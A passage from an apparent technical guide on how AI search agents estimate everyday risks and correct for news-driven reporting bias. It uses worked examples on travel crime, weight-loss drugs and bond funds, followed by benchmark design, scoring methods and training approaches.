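Official ratings don't settle the question either. The *Mexico Country Security Report* (2025) from OSAC, a security body within the US State Department, rates Mexico City "critical" for crime affecting US government interests. But the department's travel advice, *Mexico* (2026), puts the city at level 2 of 4, "exercise increased caution", and places no specific restrictions on US government employees there. Neither rating is a probability, and the travel advice is more useful for its details. For example, it warns that petty crime is frequent even in tourist areas and advises against hailing taxis on the street.

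Headlines about the trend conflict as well. In August, *Delitos aumentan en CDMX durante 2026, estas alcaldías concentran más casos* (Evaristo, 2026) reported that crime was rising in the city, including extortion and rape. In October, *Delitos de alto impacto disminuyen 64.5% en CDMX* (Mejía, 2026) reported police figures showing that high-impact crime had fallen by 64.5%. Both could be right, because some crimes can rise while the total falls, and the size of a fall depends on the starting year. Consejo Ciudadano counted 13,730 high-impact crimes in the first seven months of 2026, about 61% below the same months of 2019 but only about 7% below the average monthly pace of 2025. *CDMX encabeza delitos de fraude en el país* (unomasuno) reported that the victim survey showed crime in the city rising between 2024 and 2025, with the largest increase in fraud. For a tourist, last year's rate is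 still a reasonable guide.

| Answer from headlines | Corrected answer |
|---|---|
| Yes, Mexico City is dangerous. US security officials rate its crime threat as critical, and the US government warns travellers about terrorism and crime there. There was also a recent shooting at the Teotihuacan pyramids. Consider another destination. | You are very unlikely to be killed during a week in Mexico City. The risk is about 1 in 600,000 for a resident and probably between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 1.2 million for you. The rate for Mexico as a whole is about two and a half times the city's. Theft is a more realistic worry. Recorded serious crimes, mostly thefts and robberies, come to about 1 per 19,000 residents a week, but many go unrecorded, so the true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,300. Pickpocketing is more common still. Book cars through an app or your hotel, and take extra care at night outside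 the main tourist areas. Many of the alarming reports concern other parts of Mexico or don't take account of how many people visit. |

Each sentence before the recommendation in the first answer is based on an official source, but the answer gives no rate. The weakest number in the second answer is 1 in 1,300, because it comes from applying a national figure for all crimes to particular crimes in one city. A police count of robberies of visitors would be far better, and the agent should look for one before it falls back on figures for residents.

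The agent should mention road crashes if the user plans to drive. CDC's *Injury and Death During Travel* lists 402 deaths of US citizens in vehicle accidents abroad from 2019 to 2021, compared with 292 homicides.

### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

Suppose a user asks, "Do weight-loss injections like Wegovy make people suicidal?" Wegovy is a GLP-1 drug, meaning it mimics a hormone that reduces appetite. The agent restates the question as "How much does taking a GLP-1 drug raise the chance of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with not taking it?" It then searches for "GLP-1 suicidal ideation placebo-controlled trials meta-analysis" and for regulators' latest decisions.

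A search for incident reports would turn up the 265 reports that Reuters counted in the FDA's database in 2023, and the study that found a disproportionate share of such reports for semaglutide, Wegovy's active ingredient. To judge the first number, the agent can estimate how many cases would arise by coincidence. About 5% of US adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. The FDA's study of insurance claims included 1.16 million people who had started a GLP-1 drug, which is only some of the drugs' users. If they had the same risk as other adults, the number with such thoughts in one year would be:

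1,160,000 × 5% = 58,000

The 265 reports cover more than a decade, so nearly all cases must have gone unreported, whether or not the drugs caused any of them. The count therefore can't show whether the drugs are dangerous. Even a real increase of several thousand cases could go mostly unreported.

Unlike the reports, the trials have a comparison group. The FDA (2026) pooled 91 trials, in which 60,338 patients received a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 received a placebo. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. An earlier FDA review had also found no link, but individual trials had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain, so the agency combined them to make it more precise. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee also concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link.

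The FDA's announcement doesn't give the number of cases in each group, so the agent can't calculate the absolute risk in the trials. It can, however, estimate how large an increase trials of this size might miss. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients in both groups had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That would be about 60 patients on the drugs and 48 on a placebo. The standard error of the difference between the two rates, which measures how much it varies by chance, would be:

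√(0.001/60,338 + 0.001/47,572) = 0.00019

A 95% range extends about twice that far, or roughly 4 per 10,000, on either side of the estimate. Under this assumption, trials that found equal rates would rule out an increase of more than about 4 cases per 10,000 patients, but not a smaller one. The calculation is approximate because it treats the 91 trials as one large trial.

The claims study is larger, but it measured intentional self-harm, which is much rarer than suicidal thoughts, and only in people with type 2 diabetes. For a user without diabetes who wants to lose weight, the trials are better evidence.

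The answer should also explain the warnings on older labels. The labels of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound mentioned suicidal thoughts because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. The labels of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes had no such warning, even though one of them, Ozempic, contains the same active ingredient as Wegovy. The FDA has asked for the warning to be removed, but an agent may still find older labels, or articles that cite them, so it should check the date before treating the warning as current.

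The user's history could matter more than these averages. Several large weight-loss trials excluded people with recent major depression or a past suicide attempt, so their results are less informative about those people. The user may also be asking because they or someone close to them is having suicidal thoughts. The answer should include what to do in that case, even though the estimated effect of the drugs is small or zero.

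| Answer from headlines | Corrected answer |
|---|---|
| Possibly. The FDA has received hundreds of reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking these drugs, a study of World Health Organization data found a worrying signal, and Wegovy's label carries a warning. You may want to avoid them. | The best evidence doesn't show that these drugs cause suicidal thoughts. In 91 trials with about 108,000 patients, such thoughts and behaviour were no more common with the drugs than with a placebo. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning from their labels. About 1 in 20 US adults seriously consider suicide in any year, so some people will do so while taking one of these drugs even if it has no effect. The trials can't rule out a small increase, perhaps a few cases per 10,000 patients. They also tell us less about people who have had serious depression or attempted suicide,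 so tell your doctor if that applies to you. If you are having thoughts of suicide now, contact a doctor or a crisis line straight away (call or text 988 in the US), whatever the cause. |

The weakest number here is "a few cases per 10,000", because it depends on the assumption that 1 in 1,000 trial patients had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If 1 in 100 did, the trials could miss an increase of up to about 12 per 10,000. The agent should replace the assumption with the actual number of cases if it can find the full analysis.

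### A high-yield bond fund

A high-yield bond fund lends to companies with low credit ratings, which pay more interest because they are more likely to default. Suppose a user who wants to invest $10,000 asks whether such a fund is dangerous. The user could lose money if companies fail to repay their debts, or if the fund's price has fallen when the user needs to sell. The agent needs to estimate these risks separately.

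The agent can search for "speculative-grade annual default study" and "bond recovery rates", then look up the fund's yield, fees and duration in its latest fact sheet. This example uses round figures instead of those for a particular fund. Each year, 4% of the bonds default and lenders recover 40% of the money, both of which are close to long-run averages. The fund yields 7% and charges 0.5% a year. The expected loss from defaults is:

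4% × (1 − 0.40) = 2.4% a year, or $240

The 4% doesn't mean that the user has a 4% chance of losing everything. A typical fund holds hundreds of bonds, so the user is nearly certain to lose a little to defaults each year and extremely unlikely to lose the whole $10,000. In an average year, the interest more than covers the loss:

7% − 2.4% − 0.5% = 4.1%, or a gain of $410

Defaults and recoveries usually worsen together, because failed companies' assets sell for less when many companies fail at once. If 10% of the bonds defaulted in a recession and lenders recovered only 30%, the loss from defaults would be 10% × 0.70, or 7%. That would wipe out the interest, and the user would lose 0.5% after fees, even if the prices of the other bonds held steady.

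They probably wouldn't. When investors demand higher yields, the prices of existing bonds fall, because those bonds pay less than new ones. Duration measures how sensitive the price is. A fund with a duration of 3.5 years loses about 3.5% of its value for each percentage point that yields rise. If yields rose by 3 points in a year with average defaults, the result would be:

7% − 2.4% − 0.5% − (3.5 × 3%) = −6.4%, or a loss of $640

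The agent can also calculate that yields would have to rise by 4.1/3.5, or about 1.2 percentage points, before the user lost money over the year. This figure may be more useful than a forecast of yields, which the agent is very unlikely to get right.

Past returns give a rough idea of how often such losses happen. Broad indexes of US high-yield bonds lost money in about one calendar year in five between the late 1980s and 2025. They lost about 26% in 2008 and 11% in 2022. Defaults were rare in 2022, so an agent that looked only at default rates would have called it a safe year.

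Adding the two risks can count some losses twice. Prices often fall because investors expect more defaults, and if those defaults then happen, the earlier price fall already included part of the loss. Some of a price fall may also be temporary, since companies that don't default still repay their bonds in full at maturity. That helps a user who can wait several years, but not one who has to sell next month.

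| Answer from headlines | Answer from sellers' pages | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. These are junk bonds from struggling companies, defaults are rising, and you could lose everything. | No. The fund spreads your money over hundreds of bonds and yields 7% a year. | You are extremely unlikely to lose everything, but you could easily lose money in a single year. Defaults cost about 2.4% in an average year, or $240 of your $10,000, and the interest normally covers that. A fall in bond prices is the larger risk. US high-yield bonds have lost money in about one year in five, including 11% in 2022 and 26% in 2008, when US shares lost 37%. A rise in yields of more than about 1.2 percentage points would probably give you a loss for the year. Don't put in money you may need within the next few years. The headlines are about companies that defaulted, not the many that repaid. The 7% on sellers'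 pages leaves out defaults, fees and falling prices. |

The 3-point rise in yields is the least well-supported number, because it is a scenario for which the agent has no good base rate. It also matters more than the uncertainty about recoveries. If lenders recovered only 20% instead of 40%, the yearly loss from defaults would rise from 2.4% to 3.2%, while each extra point on yields would cost the user another 3.5%.

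## Testing whether an agent corrects for reporting bias

A few sensible answers, such as those about Mexico City and weight-loss drugs, don't prove that an agent corrects for reporting bias. The agent may have remembered the figures, or may give a calm answer to every question. A developer has to compare its estimates with true rates across many hazards, some of which people write about far more than others. No published benchmark appears to do exactly this, so the design below combines parts that researchers have used separately.

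### Choosing the hazards

US causes of death are a good starting point, because death registries miss few deaths and the population is a suitable denominator. CDC's *Leading causes of death by age group 2023* lists 680,981 deaths from heart disease, 613,352 from cancer and 162,639 from stroke. In a population of about 335 million, the risks of dying from these causes that year were about 1 in 490, 1 in 550 and 1 in 2,100.

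The test also needs a measure of over-coverage, which is a hazard's share of news coverage divided by its share of deaths. In Our World in Data's figures for the *New York Times*, this ratio ranges from about 0.1 for heart disease to more than 18,000 for terrorism. The list should include hazards from both ends of that range, because an agent that plays down every danger would score well on a list of only terrorism, murders and plane crashes. A fuller test would add side effects whose rates are known from trials, and investments whose sellers understate the risks on their web pages.

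Counts of news coverage can include irrelevant or duplicate articles. Our World in Data had to exclude "golf" from its search for articles about strokes, and an article with several web addresses could count more than once. An agent's search tool may also return a different mix of stories than a newspaper publishes. The developer should therefore run a neutral query for each hazard and count the separate harmful events in the results.

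Each question should ask for a number in the form "1 in N". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models including GPT-5.4 described risks in a narrow band of moderate words, whatever the probability. Some of that caution may be sensible on subjects such as cancer and floods, but it means a tester who scored the words would learn little. The "1 in N" format also rules out an answer of exactly zero, which has no logarithm.

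### Scoring very small risks

The Brier score is a poor measure for this test. If the true probability is p and the agent says q, its expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for the agent's error. The penalty for answering 1% when the truth is 0.01% is (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. The penalty for answering 60% when the truth is 50% is 0.01, about a hundred times as large, even though the first answer overstates the probability a hundredfold and the second overstates it by a fifth.

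The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best models trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, by 0.017 Brier points. That gap is about 170 times the penalty for the hundredfold exaggeration, so an agent could overstate every rare danger a hundredfold and hardly move in a ranking. The Brier score also doesn't show whether an agent overstates or understates a risk, because answering 0.01% when the truth is 1% adds the same 0.0001 penalty.

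Since the tester knows the true rate, the test can use the signed error of the logarithm instead:

error = log₁₀(agent's estimate / true rate)

Saying 1% when the truth is 0.01% gives an error of +2, or two orders of magnitude too high. The opposite mistake gives −2, and a correct answer gives 0. (A reward for training is a different problem, because the true rate is often unknown.)

The table applies this to an invented agent's answers about four real hazards. The homicide rate is approximate, based on Our World in Data's comparison, where homicide accounts for just under 1% of the 2.35 million deaths.

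| Hazard | True risk in 2023 | Over-coverage | Logarithm of over-coverage | Agent's answer | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 1 in 21 million | 18,240 | 4.26 | 1 in 210,000 | +2.00 |
| Homicide | 1 in 15,000 | 43 | 1.63 | 1 in 3,000 | +0.70 |
| Cancer | 1 in 550 | 0.15 | −0.82 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.26 |
| Heart disease | 1 in 490 | 0.097 | −1.01 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.31 |

The developer then plots the error against the logarithm of over-coverage and fits a straight line. Here the line is:

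error = 0.09 + 0.44 × log₁₀(over-coverage)

The slope of 0.44 measures reporting bias. For every tenfold increase in over-coverage, the agent's answer rises by a factor of 10^0.44, or nearly three, relative to the truth. The intercept of 0.09 measures general alarmism, and means the agent would overstate a hazard with proportionate coverage by a factor of about 1.2.

A second agent might estimate every risk at three times its true value. All its errors would be +0.48, so its slope would be 0 and its intercept 0.48. Better searching would help that agent little, but a fixed correction would work well. Real models may be somewhat alarmist in general. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models expressed far more concern than humans about risks to health and safety, though it tested older models such as GPT-4o and measured concern instead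 of probabilities.

The slope also doesn't depend on which causes are on the list. Adding or removing causes multiplies every over-coverage ratio by the same factor, which moves all the points sideways by the same distance. This changes the intercept, unless the slope is zero, but not the slope.

Jhang used a similar method for the problems that stated a base rate, fitting a line to the models' answers and the base rates in log-odds. Correct answers would give a slope of 1. But the study first raised any answer below 0.5% to 0.5%. Doing that here would turn an answer of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 200 and erase the errors that matter.

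There are only four hazards, so terrorism strongly affects the line. Without terrorism, the slope is 0.39. If nine-tenths of the terrorism articles were about attacks abroad, the over-coverage of terrorism at home would be about 1,800 and the slope would be 0.52. Because the scale is logarithmic, even a tenfold error in the coverage figure does not change the conclusion much.

The slope can be high even for an agent that has read no news, which is a more serious problem. An agent that answers "1 in 10,000" to every question will overstate terrorism, which is very rare and heavily covered, and understate heart disease, which is common and lightly covered. Its slope on these four hazards is 0.86, nearly twice that of the agent in the table. The developer therefore has to separate the effect of coverage from a tendency to give middling answers.

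### Matched pairs, with and without search

Matched pairs do this by comparing hazards with nearly equal rates and unequal coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, and the National Weather Service's *Summary of Natural Hazard Statistics for 2023 in the United States* lists 14 deaths from lightning. The two risks are about 1 in 21 million and 1 in 24 million. A tendency to give middling answers would raise both estimates by about the same factor, so it drops out of the comparison. (The developer would have to measure the coverage of lightning separately, and keep out articles about the Tampa Bay Lightning, an ice hockey team.)

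The test also needs pairs of common hazards, such as stroke and accidents. Stroke caused 7% of the deaths in Our World in Data's comparison, and accidents other than drug overdoses caused 7.8%. The accidents' share of coverage was slightly higher than their share of deaths, while stroke's was far lower.

The agent should answer each question once with its search tool and once without. Suppose the answers for the first pair are:

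| | Terrorism | Lightning | Terrorism risk divided by lightning risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 24 million | 1.1 |
| Without search | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 million | 2 |
| With search | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Even without searching, the agent rates terrorism as twice as likely to kill as lightning, perhaps because of what it read in training. Searching raises that ratio from 2 to 10, making the distortion five times as large. Searching also doubles the estimate for lightning, but a general increase like that would raise both estimates by the same factor and not change the ratio.

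One pair is weak evidence, because terrorism and lightning differ in more than coverage. An agent might overstate any harm that someone causes deliberately. If the base-10 logarithm of the ratio varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 25 pairs has a 95% range of about ±0.2, which is a factor of 1.6 in either direction. An agent's answers also vary between runs, so each question needs several runs.

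The developer can find out where an error enters by asking for an estimate and a range before the search, after the agent has looked for a base rate, and after it has read incident reports. The results from each stage should be kept separate. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied agents over as many as 50 steps and found that averaging all the steps could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. They also point out that good calibration at each step doesn't ensure good calibration for the whole run. If an agent gets the count right 80% of the time and the denominator right 80% of the time, it could get both right in 60% to 80% of runs, depending on how often the errors occur together.

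Researchers have made similar comparisons without a search tool. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asked models to estimate the probability of an outcome with and without a recent example of it, and scored the difference between the two answers. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the amount of evidence from the rate. In one task, a larger group had 16 positive and 8 negative records, while a smaller group had 9 positive and 4 negative. The smaller group had the higher positive rate, 69% against 67%, but in seven of eight settings with counts like these, the models chose it less than half the time. When both groups had the same number of records, the models favoured the one with the higher rate in seven of eight settings. A two-point difference is easy to miss, so the result would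 be more worrying if it held for larger differences.

### Invented worlds with a fixed rate

Real hazards always differ in several ways, but in an invented world the developer can change only what gets published. Xiao and Yu's harness shows how to build such a world. A program makes the documents by drawing names from lists, picking dates and filling in templates. It starts from a fixed random seed so that it can produce the same world again.

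For a risk test, the program could generate a city with 2 million visits and 200 attacks, then apply a publication filter that decides which events lead to a page. In one version of the city, 5% of the attacks lead to a page, and in another, 50% do. The same attacks happen to the same people in both, so the true rate stays at 1 in 10,000 while the number of accounts rises from 10 to 100. Every version also contains a police page with the number of attacks and a tourist board page with the number of visits, so a good agent should give the same answer in each.

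This reasoning depends on the two official pages. An agent that had neither those pages nor knowledge of the filter should raise its estimate if it found 100 accounts instead of 10, because the larger number would be evidence of a higher rate.

The developer should also vary the true rate while keeping the number of accounts the same, to catch agents that have stopped reacting to anything. If the city has 2,000 attacks, a filter that publishes 0.5% of them yields 10 accounts, and a filter that publishes 5% yields 100. The table shows how two bad agents would answer in the four worlds.

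| Attacks | Accounts published | Correct answer | Agent that follows the headlines | Agent that calls everything safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The developer can use these answers to calculate two slopes on logarithmic scales, one for how the agent's estimate responds to the true rate and one for how it responds to the number of accounts. The slope for the true rate should be 1, and the slope for the number of accounts should be 0. The agent that follows the headlines scores 0 for the true rate and 1 for the accounts, and the agent that calls everything safe scores 0 on both. A real agent will probably fall in between. If its slope for the accounts is 0.2, ten times as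 many accounts multiply its estimate by about 1.6.

The average signed error would miss the first agent's fault completely. Its errors are 0, +1, −1 and 0, so they average zero.

Other filters can test the remaining kinds of reporting bias. A filter that imitates a seller might let through hundreds of happy reviews and block nearly every complaint. A filter based on shame might hide most cases from the police as well, leaving an anonymous survey as the only reliable source. In a harder version, the developer removes the official pages and tells the agent what share of attacks the newspapers cover. The developer can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct answer and how much it should change with the number of reports.

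Invented pages are short and tidy, and two official pages are easier to find among fifty documents than on the live web, so an agent that succeeds in these worlds may still fail elsewhere. A failure is more informative, because the agent had all the information it needed.

### What existing benchmarks measure

SeekBench (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*) tests whether search agents answer only when they have enough evidence. Three experts labelled more than 1,800 steps in 190 agent runs, marking whether the evidence at each turn was clear and whether it was sufficient to answer the question. GPT-4.1-mini then applied the same labels to 28,493 further runs on seven sets of factual questions.

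The agents all used models of about 7 billion parameters. In 63% of runs, the untrained model answered without ever having clear and sufficient evidence. A few worked examples in the prompt lowered this to 51%, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, lowered it to 35%. (*DoGBench* cites a figure of 76.5% from SeekBench, which matches none of these averages and may describe a single agent.) The trained agents were right 32% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8% when they answered without supporting evidence.

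However, the trained agents failed to answer despite good evidence more often than the untrained model did, in 8.5% of runs compared with 3%. A combined measure of both faults therefore improved only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.309. The trained agents' reasoning was also less often supported by what they had retrieved than the reasoning of the model with worked examples.

SeekBench's questions have short factual answers, so its labels for sufficient evidence would need to change for questions about danger. Otherwise, five clear accounts of robberies may count as sufficient evidence that a city is dangerous. A developer could reuse the method by counting evidence as sufficient only when it includes the number of cases and a matching denominator.

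*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tests whether models can recognize what might mislead a reader. Two annotators marked 50 news articles for nine "triggers", features of a text that exploit readers' mental shortcuts, and a third person settled the final labels. Two triggers especially relevant to danger are giving bad news disproportionate weight and using one victim's story to stand for a larger problem.

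Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then looked for the triggers. Their scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses triggers or reports false ones. With ten annotated examples, the models scored 0.64 to 0.69 at naming the triggers in an article, close to the 0.75 from scoring one annotator's labels against the other's. The best model scored 0.22 at marking the passages responsible, compared with 0.50 for the annotators.

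The models often reacted to negative words instead of slanted writing. They reported the bad-news trigger in 39 articles on average, while the final labels had it in 23. Of the passages they marked for this trigger that no annotator had marked for anything, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. All six models marked a plain report of a death toll. The annotators also disagreed about this trigger, with one finding it in 24 articles and the other in 11. The models received only one-line definitions.

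An agent that followed such judgments might discount a death count it needs for a base rate. BAIT also does not cover how stories are selected. An accurate and neutral article about a robbery contains no trigger, but it is online because a robbery happened.

Forecasting benchmarks test the final probability. In Metaculus's FutureEval, AI systems forecast events that have not yet happened. The spring 2026 round had 173 AI systems and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system in the summer 2026 round.

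Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. Some questions come from prediction markets and the rest from databases of statistics, conflicts and share prices. The institute suggests that models may have an advantage on the database questions because they require looking up data and establishing base rates, which an agent also has to do for a risk question.

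These standings are encouraging, but they are little evidence of whether agents correct for reporting bias. Neither benchmark pairs questions by how much coverage the events receive. ForecastBench's scale is a version of the Brier score adjusted for difficulty, as Epoch AI explains, so large relative errors about tiny risks barely affect it. A system can also do well by copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. An agent answering a traveller's question about a city has no market price to copy.

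### How a test can mislead

An agent may score well because it remembers the answer, not because it corrects for reporting bias, since the rates of well-known hazards appear in many training documents. The run without search detects some of this, but an agent can also fill gaps from memory while it searches. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models invented texts about 995 public figures and about people with matched control names. The models followed the text when it contradicted what they knew about a famous person, but relied on memory when the text lacked the relevant information. An agent that finds only robbery stories about Paris may similarly supply a crime rate from memory. A developer can measure this by giving the agent the same pages twice, once with the real city's name and once with an invented one.

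In SeekBench, Shao and colleagues dropped any question that agents got right without a search. Doing the same in a risk test could leave too few over-covered hazards to measure a slope, because the rates that models remember may belong mostly to heavily covered hazards. It is better to keep the questions that agents can answer from memory and report them separately, alongside questions about obscure statistics of the kind that *OPENESTIMATE* used to make recall unlikely.

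The answer can also leak through the search tool. If a test asks for forecasts of events that have already happened, the agent may find a page written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111, although 1.65% of its search results leaked information. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 results per question would see at least one leak in 28% of questions if leaks were independent. For the mortality questions, the developer should block the test's own web page and articles that compare death rates with news coverage, such as Our World in Data's. Official tables should stay available, because finding them is part of the skill being tested.

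Sometimes the correct answer is in dispute. CDC lists 222,698 deaths from unintentional injuries in 2023, but Our World in Data's figure for accidents implies about 183,000, because it puts drug overdoses in a separate category. The difference is only 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, much smaller than the errors the test is meant to detect. Unrecorded crime is a larger problem. If the true number of serious crimes in Mexico City could be up to 15 times the recorded number, the correct answer is uncertain by 1.2 orders of magnitude. The developer can set a range of acceptable answers, count only answers outside it as errors, and measure each error from the nearest end of the range.

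Terrorism is difficult because its death toll varies widely from year to year. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Averaged over 2001 to 2023, that is about 130 deaths a year, eight times the 2023 count. Whoever writes the question therefore has to specify whether it is about deaths in a particular year or the long-run risk.

Finally, an agent can score well by calling everything safe, because the Brier score barely penalizes this when the risks are small. Matched pairs won't reveal the problem either, because the agent gives the same answer for both hazards, just as an agent that ignores coverage would. The invented worlds do reveal it, because the agent's answer stays at 1 in 100,000 when the number of attacks rises from 200 to 2,000.

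The test should therefore include hazards that really are dangerous, and cases where alarming reports are the first sign of a change, such as a police strike or a new vaccine with a rare side effect. The developer should count large overestimates and large underestimates separately. Suppose an agent understates 6 of 10 serious dangers more than tenfold but answers 90 questions about minor ones correctly. It is within a factor of ten on 94% of the questions, yet it greatly understates most of the serious dangers.

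## Training an agent to make the correction

If tests show that an agent exaggerates heavily covered dangers, its developer can change its instructions, train it on worked examples, or reward it for accurate probabilities. Each option is more expensive than the one before. The developer can also alter the model's internal activity while it runs. This takes little computing, but it requires access to the model's internals and can damage its other abilities, so it is usually a last resort. Published studies have trained models in related skills, such as stating honest confidence and forecasting from news, but not in correcting for reporting bias.

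### Instructions and fixed corrections

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a long prompt to AlphaBet, a forecasting agent that learns from past news. In a step called "Set the outside view first", the agent must find out how often similar events happen, start from that figure, and move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. The prompt also tells it to calculate only with numbers it has found, because a simulation based on guesses produces another guess. The agent had the same instructions before and after training, so we can't tell from the results how much the instructions helped. In the prompt trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, a similar instruction produced a small gain, but the main analysis didn't confirm it.

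General warnings about bias can make a model's judgments less accurate. *CogBias* tested such warnings on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment tasks, which included base-rate neglect. These models are old, but a developer should still test such an instruction before relying on it.

A developer can also correct the model's answers afterwards instead of training it, for example by dividing by three if the agent triples every risk. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite a separate calibrator that did better than fine-tuning a model for forecasting. They recommend comparing any training method with such a calibrator on the same data and computing budget, since otherwise an improvement may be credited to training when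 a simple formula could have achieved it. But dividing by three would not help an agent that overstates the risk of terrorism and understates the risk of heart disease. To correct both, the software would need to take into account how heavily the media cover each hazard.

### Worked examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce the text in a set of examples. For a search-using agent, an example can be a full record of searches, pages, reasoning and a final answer.

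Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a collection of 1,568 past events from the prediction market Polymarket, along with 18.8 million dated news articles. An agent forecasts each event at several past dates and can search only the articles published by then. The developer already knows the outcome and can score the forecast at once. Search and calculation tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models tested. The best model's Brier score was 0.546, still behind the market's 0.498. (This version of the score adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

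The team then recorded a large Qwen model's research on 1,028 of the events and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to imitate that research. On 230 later events, the smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 and its accuracy rose from 35% to 43%. It also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4. The gain is large mainly because the model did so badly before training. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, which is better than the untrained model and only slightly worse than the trained one.

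A model trained to imitate another model also copies its mistakes, including any reporting bias. A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly is a better teacher where the developer can write one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task that has five rounds. In each round, a model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know, then sees which flight the user preferred. An exact Bayesian program can do the same task by keeping a probability for every possible set of preferences and updating those probabilities after each choice.

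One copy of Google's Gemma-2 9B was trained on the program's recommendations and another on the users' true choices. On new users, the first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the second and 33% for random guessing. This measure favours the first copy because it counts agreement with the program, not whether users were satisfied. But the first copy also came closer to being unsure when it should be. Its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the program's, compared with 0.30 for the second copy.

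The true answer can be a poor training target when the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose an agent has found five robbery stories but no count of visitors. If its training example gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent learns to state a precise figure it couldn't have known. The better target is the wide range that a Bayesian program would compute from the same pages.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains models on such a program's beliefs as well as its choices. For each task, a generator makes a few thousand practice episodes whose hidden answers don't appear in the test. In a film recommendation task, the model learns to write down its estimate of the user's tastes and then a score for each film, before recommending the film with the highest score. An agent could similarly learn to write down the base rate, the number of reports it expects and the updated rate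 before answering a risk question.

### Rewards for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the developer's software scores them and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the software rewards only correct answers, a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and the scoring does not encourage the model to express doubt.

Search can make the resulting overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools, and with tools after reinforcement learning, and compared its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

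| Questions | Tool | No tool | With tool | With tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Searching still raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, but the agent was more confident in its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code often fails with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. Similarly, an agent that searches for information about danger and finds ten robbery stories gets no warning that the sample is biased.

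Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed a reward that makes overconfidence costly. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the software subtracts the Brier score of that confidence from the usual reward for being right:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it comes to p². The model therefore does best by stating its true confidence and choosing the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p.

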